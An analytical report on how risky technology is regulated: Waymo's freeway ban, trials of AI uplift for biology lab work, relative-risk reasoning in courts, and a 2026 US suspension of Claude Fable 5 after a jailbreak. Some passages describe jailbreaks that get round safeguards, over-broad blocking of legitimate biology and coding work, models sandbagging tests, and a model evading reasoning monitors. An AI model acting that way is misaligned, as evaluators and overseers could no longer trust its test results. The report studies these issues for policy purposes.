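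On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, for both driverless testing and commercial rides. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the repeated incursions posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because there were workers and equipment in the closures (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo noted that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Its cars could still use California's city streets, whereas the DMV had taken all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road. The April rules expressly allow such partial restrictions, including limits on speed, weather and fleet size.

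Four cars are a small sample, but the DMV had a better reason to act, because the November incidents were evidence that Waymo's earlier fix for this fault had not worked. Waymo's 82% reduction does not count against the ban, because the comparison leaves out freeways. The DMV had no freeway crash rate either, so the ban may cause more injuries than it prevents by moving passengers into cars with human drivers. That risk seems worth taking for a while, given the harm a car at freeway speed could do to a road crew. Waymo again has the burden of proof, since the restriction lasts until it shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

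### Which of these conditions hold for general-purpose models

Staged permits work for cars because cars can do only limited harm in the early stages, and the later stages provide enough data to show whether a fleet is dangerous. Over 50,000 miles, a fleet five times as dangerous as the human drivers in Waymo's cities would have an average of 0.9 injury crashes, against 0.2 for human drivers. It would also have a 39% chance of having none, in which case the danger would go unnoticed. Over a million miles it would have about 19, against 4, which would be hard to miss. The regulator would have discovered the danger, but there would have been about 15 extra injury crashes.

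Kalra and Paddock recommend rules of this kind, which generate evidence through pilot projects and change as the evidence comes in. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) adds that judging a car only by its safety on its first day can hide a worthwhile trade, in which society accepts small risks early for larger gains later. The trade is attractive only if the worst early accident is small. A taxi crash usually hurts a few people, but an AI model that helped one early user build a biological weapon could do enormous harm.

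Everyday failures of general-purpose models, such as faulty code or bad advice, are frequent enough for this kind of statistics, but catastrophic misuse, like deaths in the RAND calculation, is too rare. It may be far rarer per use than those deaths, and it also depends on who the users are. A company that starts with a few thousand trusted customers could record no misuse for a year and learn almost nothing about what attackers would do.

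Harm from AI is also harder to count than harm from driverless cars. A crash leaves physical damage, police records provide a human crash rate for comparison, and miles driven measure exposure. AI developers can count conversations, but there is no agreed definition of a harmful one and usually no human rate to compare it with. The IIHS researchers could not judge Waymo's rivals because they had data on crashes but not on miles driven. A regulator that collected reports of AI incidents could avoid that problem by also requiring figures on use.

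Tracing a crash to Waymo is easy because Waymo runs the car, and California requires a recorder that keeps the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. A developer that hosts its own model may have equally good logs of what the model did. But the injury often happens later, elsewhere and through another person's actions, and the victim may not know that a model was involved. When people run downloaded copies of a model, there may be no operator with a log.

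Gradual exposure is the part of the permit system that applies best to AI. A developer can open a hosted model to its staff, then to a limited group and then to everyone, and can withdraw one feature much as the DMV withdrew permission to drive on freeways. Limits on a model are less secure than limits on where a car can drive, because a user may get round a ban on a topic by rephrasing the question. Publishing a model for download skips the staged release. The closest match to a robotaxi is probably a hosted AI agent with a narrow job, such as paying invoices. Its mistakes leave records, and the developer can cap losses by limiting the size and number of payments.

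## Trials of AI help with biological laboratory work

Regulators can count driverless car crashes, but biological attacks aided by AI models are too rare to study that way. Researchers instead measure whether a model helps people do the laboratory work that such an attack would need.

### The trial with 153 novices

The largest trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped lab. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to a group that could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Before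 the assignment, everyone took the same four-hour class in using language models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody could make anything dangerous. They told participants what to achieve but not how. The main outcome, which they fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

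Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative risk (RR) is the first rate divided by the second, or 0.79; an RR above 1 would mean that the AI group did better. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it.

| Task | RR | 95% interval |
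|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Pipetting (preparatory) | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA (follow-up) | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one significant result is weak evidence. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these comparisons overlap heavily because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed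 the earlier ones.

After seeing the results, the team pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. This gave an estimated RR of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.) The model also gave a chance of about 85% that AI helped at all. The RR of 1.42 is probably the best single estimate from the trial, though much of the information behind it comes from the easier tasks.

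Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few actual successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Ruling out a large effect would require a trial about six times the size. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded either way, a trial would need about 460 people per group to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that stays below 2.

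The trial was easier than a real attempt because the researchers supplied the lab and the materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process from start to finish. It was also harder, because participants worked part-time for eight weeks, could not ask another person for help and were not allowed to study at home, which are limits a determined attacker would not accept.

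### Why the models did not help more

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and that is hard to convey in text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, better models may not remove it.

The chat transcripts suggest another explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before the bench work. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. But according to their notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method in their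 final attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%.

Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. Those who chose correctly may also have been better at bench work, so 41% is an upper estimate of what the rest would have achieved with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes. The 2025 result therefore does not prove that novices lack the necessary hands-on skill, because it partly reflects errors that developers have since fixed.

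Uplift has been much larger in tasks that people can do at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Some problems took up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and 17% with AI, an RR of about 3.4. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. The sample was small, and only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests.

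The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar effect on planning. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus when they used AI as when they used only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a more recent trial that used a different comparison. Novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan with help from either a pre-release version of Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing rival. The trial was meant to estimate how much Beam would add to the help that people could already get. It involved no laboratory work, so it could not test whether the plans would succeed. The comparison is sensible for a company deciding on one release, but if every company relies on it,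 each new model might add only a little risk to the last one, and the total increase could still become large.

### The licensing body's reading

A licensing body would use such a trial to estimate how much harm a release might add. Suppose people make *N* attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability *p* without the model, and each success does harm *H*. The model then adds this much expected harm a year:

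*N* × *p* × (RR − 1) × *H*

For example, suppose ten groups a year try to cause an outbreak that would do $1 trillion of damage, and each has a 0.02% chance of success without AI. The expected harm without the model is $2 billion a year. An RR of 1.4 would add $0.8 billion, and an RR of 2.6, at the top of the trial's interval, would add $3.2 billion.

These inputs are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. The closest substitute is a survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3% before they learned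 the trial's result and 0.2% afterwards. Most of them had expected AI to help far more than it did in the trial.

The survey also suggests that putting a laboratory RR straight into the formula gives a regulator too high an estimate. When respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which AI raised novices' success fivefold, from 5% to 25%, their median forecast of an outbreak only a little more than doubled, to 0.7%. The smaller increase makes sense because attackers face obstacles besides laboratory skill, and some outbreaks would have nothing to do with AI. The middle half of the first-round forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so the regulator's uncertainty about the number of attackers and their chances matters far more than the width of the trial's interval.

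Whether the regulator should use 1.4 or 2.6 depends partly on the burden of proof. A regulator who wants the best estimate should use the pooled figure of 1.4, which already averages over the possible values. If the developer has to show that its model is safe, the regulator should use the upper end, 2.6. If the law set the limit at a doubling of novices' success, whichever side had the burden of proof would lose if it relied on a trial like Hong's, because the interval includes values below and above 2.

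The trial can't show how a model affects *N*, because all the participants had already agreed to take part and were paid to do so. In real life, a patient and knowledgeable assistant might persuade more people that an attack was worth trying. If a model doubled the number of attempts and had an RR of 1.4, expected harm would be 2.8 times as high.

### The court's reading

If the victims of a successful attack sue the developer of a model the attacker used, they must show, among other things, that the attack would probably have failed without the model.

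Take 1,000 attempts with the model, of which a fraction *r*₁ succeed, and suppose that a fraction *r*₀ would have succeeded without it. The model then caused 1,000 × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) of the 1,000 × *r*₁ successes. For a success picked at random, the probability that the model caused it is

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁ = 1 − *r*₀/*r*₁ = 1 − 1/RR

Lawyers and epidemiologists call this the probability of causation. The 48% figure for Vioxx came from the same calculation. The probability exceeds one half, the "more likely than not" standard, only when the relative risk is above 2.

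The two readings of the trial can then sit side by side, using the invented figures from above for the licensing body.

| RR | Where it comes from | Added expected harm per year | Probability that the model caused a given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | Core tasks, best estimate | None (a $0.4 billion reduction) | 0% |
| 1.4 | All tasks pooled, best estimate | $0.8 billion | 29% |
| 2.0 | Legal threshold | $2 billion | 50% |
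| 2.6 | Top of both intervals | $3.2 billion | 62% |

At an RR of 1.4, the licensing body could justify imposing precautions costing up to $800 million a year if they removed the added risk. Victims would lose in court, because the probability that AI caused their harm would be only 29%. If the uncertainty in the pooled estimate is roughly normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true RR is above 2 is only about 13%.

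The US judge Jack Weinstein described this difference about 40 years ago. According to *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on the legal blog Tortini, he wrote that an agency may prohibit a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship", while a court needs a probability above 50%.

The all-or-nothing threshold also gives developers odd incentives. At an RR of 1.4, the model causes 29 of every 100 successful attacks, and the developer pays for none. At an RR of 2.6, it causes 62, and the developer pays for all 100. Making developers pay each victim in proportion to the probability that the model caused the harm would remove the jump in liability, but courts would then award money to many people the model had not harmed.

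### Why courts and statisticians dispute the rule

Some American courts have accepted the rule. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists several decisions from the 1980s about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), the court held that a relative risk above 2 was enough to meet the plaintiff's burden of proof on causation.

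The rule treats the person in court as an average member of the group researchers studied. An attacker with a biology degree, or one who ignored the model's advice, is not an average novice. Courts usually also have evidence about the individual case, such as the chat logs in lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots. A log showing that the attacker failed repeatedly at one step, asked the model and then succeeded would be much better evidence than any trial average. According to the legal scholar Wright, German courts do not accept a bare statistical probability, however high, unless the judge is also convinced that the fact is true.

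Statisticians have a different objection, which is that the formula assumes the model never made anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose six people in 100 would succeed without a model and a different six would succeed with it, because it helps some people and misleads others. RR is then 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though the model caused all six successes among the people using it. So 1 − 1/RR is a minimum, even when researchers know RR exactly. This matters in practice here because the transcripts from the 2025 trial contain a good deal of bad advice.

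The formula can also fail when a model speeds up an attack that would have happened anyway. If every attacker succeeds a year sooner with the model, the totals with and without it are eventually the same. RR is then 1, even though the model changed when every attack happened and perhaps who the victims were. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, raises this objection for diseases. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate RR within particular periods after exposure. That would also work for uplift trials if researchers record when each person succeeds, as Hong and colleagues did.

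The probability of causation also depends on what "without the model" means. A developer could argue that the attacker would have used a rival's chatbot instead. If five companies offer equally helpful models, removing any one of them changes nothing, so by this test none of the five caused the attack. The probability also varies by task. Zhang and colleagues' RR of 3.4 for desk problems implies a probability of causation of about 71%, against 29% for the pooled laboratory tasks, so plaintiffs would cite the first figure and developers the second.

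The 5% threshold for statistical significance limits how often chance alone would produce an apparent effect where none exists, while the 50% threshold in court concerns the cause of one particular injury. Barnes (2001), in *Too Many Probabilities*, writes that judges and lawyers who are new to statistics confuse the two and want to believe that science is stricter, because scientists usually accept a 5% chance of error and courts seem to accept 49%. Even if a trial with 100,000 people established beyond doubt that the relative risk is 1.4, the probability that the exposure caused a particular victim's injury would still be 29%.

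Scientists can also reasonably consider the consequences of a mistake when deciding whether to call something a cause. The National Academies give the example of declaring a substance toxic when its toxicity is uncertain, because the potential harm is much greater than the benefit of using it. This is a good reason for a licensing body to act, but it is not evidence about who caused a past injury, so a court should be careful about adopting the licensing body's conclusion.

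### How developers act on such evidence

Developers already make decisions like those of a licensing body, under rules they wrote themselves. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. In effect, Anthropic had taken on the burden of proving that the model did not need them.

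Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, had not crossed CB-2.

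Decisions about the lower threshold are now routine, and the difficult ones concern the higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic found that the earlier Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. It limits direct access to Mythos models to vetted users and offers the public a version with extra safeguards, called Claude Fable.

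Anthropic strengthened protections for CB-1 once it could not rule out the danger, but for CB-2 it has used its best judgment and accepted some doubt. The difference may be justified, since the models already have the CB-1 safeguards, but it means the standard of proof is looser for the greater danger.

The evidence on CB-2 is also of a different kind, because nobody has run anything like the 153-person trial with teams of experts working on new designs. Anthropic has run small uplift trials of its own, including one on virology protocols, and has asked experts to probe its models. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR highlighted how much Anthropic depends on labor-intensive tests. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.2 in his November review, *Fable and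 Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

OpenAI has a similar system and rates both its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Both companies are being more cautious than the laboratory trial alone would require, since it found no significant benefit to novices on the main outcome. That seems reasonable, because the models have improved since 2025 and a safeguard is much less disruptive than cancelling a release. But it can still get in the way of users. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that Fable 5 handed users over to a weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Anthropic points out that dangerous and useful research can look alike, as when scientists developed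 captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. Uplift trials like the one Hong's team ran do not measure how much legitimate research a safeguard prevents, which a licensing body would also need to know.

### What tests before release can miss

Four new frontier models came out while Hong's trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, published one organiser's lessons from the trial. It cost $1.9 million, whereas a pivotal drug trial can cost $30 million or more. The organiser thinks the main barrier to running more such trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially for operations. This one took a team of four more than a year. Such trials also fit badly with release schedules, because a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

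The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using them to check the faster automated tests that companies run on every model. If a trial finds a danger, the company can tighten the safeguards on models it has already released. METR acknowledges that this works only if the release is reversible and the risk is tolerable in the meantime. A result that arrives six months late is therefore of little use for a model that people can download.

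The automated tests are also becoming less informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks no longer distinguished between models, although a group of harder ones still did. Low scores were reassuring when models scored below experts, but models now often score above experts, so the same tests can no longer rule out a danger.

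Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and the people who used the models most were not noticeably more successful at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone than novices using them. People will probably get better at using models, so a model's uplift can grow after release even if the developer never changes it. For this reason, METR warns that trials may underestimate how much a model would help in real life, and wants regulators to weigh trials alongside other evidence.

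Refusals complicate the scoring because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge, which a user could extract by getting round the safeguards. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on one set of virology tasks, they scored refusals as zero. This measures the help the models gave but may understate their knowledge. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some of its biology tests, which gives a cautious upper estimate. Neither method accounts for a model that deliberately answers badly.

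A model that can tell a test from real use could hide what it knows, which would make a low score much less useful to a licensing body. This possibility matters more as models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. These warnings are about a model's behaviour more than its knowledge of biology.

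Long trials with human participants are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests than exam questions are, because a beginner's muddled requests over several weeks look much like ordinary use. These trials are also the slowest tests to run, so a regulator has to choose between quick results from tests the model may have recognised and more reliable results about older models.

Old results are also a problem in court, because a victim would need an uplift estimate for the version the attacker used, with the safeguards it had at the time. The developer may have withdrawn that version by the time the case is heard, and no one could measure its uplift unless the developer had kept a copy.

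## The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5

Until June 2026, Anthropic decided for itself when its models were safe enough to release. That month, the US government made it withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. The concern was hacking, and the dispute was largely about how much one test result proved.

Anthropic had introduced its first Mythos model in April. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so the company gave it only to selected organisations, which were to repair their own systems before attackers caught up. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

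### From voluntary review to export controls

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of powerful models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental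 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic says it had explicit approval. According to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had made clear that Fable would be the first test case for the executive order. But the agencies had until August 1 to produce the tests, so Anthropic had no published threshold to meet.

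Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. At least five other companies called officials too.

On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models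 for everyone that night.

Lutnick was using export controls, the rules on what US companies may send abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which the Commerce Department had never used, according to an expert quoted by Reuters. The other lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. It is doubtful that either ground covers a chatbot, because the department had advised three times since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

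The standard of proof was loose. "Unacceptable risk" is not defined by a set probability, and the department did not have to show that any foreign army had used the models or was likely to. Once the letter arrived, Anthropic had to persuade the department to lift the controls or grant a licence.

### The government's evidence

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the fullest public defence of the decision. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports him as saying that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". FOX Business's account goes further, describing a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

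Officials had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today. Amazon also had little reason to invent a fault in Anthropic's model, since it had invested at least $13 billion in the company. That investment makes Amazon's report more credible, but it has no bearing on how serious the fault was.

The government also worried about who already had access to Mythos. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 trusted organisations for approval, and later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

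These two concerns call for different evidence, because the jailbreak involved Fable's safeguards and the worry about China involved the choice of Mythos customers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter covered both models on the same ground and did not explain which military-intelligence uses they enabled. That omission matters because a foreign intelligence service that gets around Fable's safeguards is a threat only if it gains something useful.

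### Anthropic's evidence

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued that night, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, but the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic therefore probably knew what Amazon had done but not why the NSA found it alarming, which made it hard to answer the government's case, as opposed to Amazon's.

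Anthropic's main evidence from before the release came from testing. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrower jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

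Those failures couldn't rule out a later success, and no test before release could. Amazon found a method that worked on some tasks within two days of release. The government could reasonably ask what a hostile intelligence service might find in two months.

Anthropic's stronger evidence was that less capable models could match the results of the jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the Amazon method in general terms, as a way of prompting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

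Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the report and access to the models can easily repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with its contents. She considered the work to be what defenders ordinarily ask such a model to do. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* notes that, by all accounts, the abilities in the report were not cutting-edge. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, though signatures are much weaker evidence than a test.

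### What other models can already do

A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard failed, but it is evidence of added danger only if it gives attackers an ability they could not easily get elsewhere. For example, a thief who breaks the lock on a cupboard of kitchen knives does not make the town more dangerous if every supermarket sells the same knives.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to break into computer systems, and 2% succeed with models that are already available. If the jailbreak gives them only what those models offer, they still succeed 20 times. If it gives them the full ability of Mythos and raises their success rate to 10%, they succeed 100 times. The danger therefore depends on which kind of jailbreak Amazon had found. If the probability that it unlocks the full ability is *q*, the expected number of extra successes is 80*q*.

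Anthropic's comparison lowers *q* but doesn't reduce it to zero, because it covers the tasks in Amazon's report, and Amazon may not have tried anything harder. A more decisive test would apply the same technique to problems that only Mythos can solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes is about the easier tasks.

The government also compared models. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. The official was considering everything the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed completely, whereas Anthropic was measuring what the model had done after one partial failure. Both are reasonable things to assess, but much of the public argument confused them.

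Comparing a model with its rivals would have weaknesses if it became a general rule. If one careless company releases a model with a dangerous ability, every other company can claim that its own safeguards against that ability are pointless. The total danger can also rise through many small steps, as with Reflection's test of Beam. A regulator could limit both problems by comparing new models only with those available on a fixed date. It would also have to consider cost and convenience, because a model that finds a flaw in a minute for a few cents may help attackers even if a slower one could find it eventually.

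Taking Fable offline did not stop anyone from using Kimi K2.7 for the tasks Amazon had reported, so the order could reduce the danger only by preventing uses of Fable that went beyond those tasks.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. After Fable's return, it published an early version, which has four parts.

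| Part | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
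| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the method | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted researcher | Already public |

The scores are added to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if it understates the danger, for example because no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, however easy it is to use.

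Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would be rated above level 0. One that found it today would be rated level 0, because ordinary scanners now detect it.

Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's discovery would probably also be at level 0. The scale therefore incorporates Anthropic's position in the June argument. That is reasonable for measuring the harm a known jailbreak adds, but a harmless result can also be the first sign of a broader weakness. Because scoring stops at zero, reviewers could dismiss such a sign too early unless they also test whether the method works on harder tasks.

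The draft doesn't settle when a government should act. Anthropic promises to begin deploying protections immediately after confirming the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. But it does not propose a severity level at which a model should go offline, or say who would decide if the developer and the government disagreed about the score.

### The terms of restoration

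Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access for a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the diversion risks and that appropriate safeguards were in place. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that he also reserved the right to change the list at any time. Restoring the more dangerous model first makes sense if the risk depends mainly on who is using it.

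On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the method in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, in Anthropic's words, that they were "extraordinarily strong".

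The 99% figure applies only to that one method, and a low failure rate doesn't stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To cover this gap, Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse. It says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

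The drawback is more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Fable sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, as it does with biology questions. Anthropic did not give a rate for these errors, and even a low rate can affect many people because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million daily coding requests come from attackers, and the classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 requests from attackers and about 10,000 harmless ones.

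Tests of the original safeguards give some idea of how uneven the losses to users can be. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI first let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable refused, then counted those refusals as failures. Fable's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Safeguards could therefore make Fable much less useful to people in a few fields while barely changing the average over all users.

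The new classifier also affects defenders. Mowshowitz's *Fable 6 The Return of the King* quotes the security expert Alex Stamos, who argued that American models would become much less useful for defensive work outside the trusted group and that security firms would turn to Chinese models. Mowshowitz thought Stamos overstated some of the consequences and expected the safeguards to become less obstructive over time.

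Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, share significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises resemble the voluntary review in the executive order, but Anthropic made them after the government had shut down its best models. It is unclear which of the changes satisfied the government, and neither side immediately explained when FOX Business asked for comment (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Lutnick wrote only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

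### Licensing without published standards

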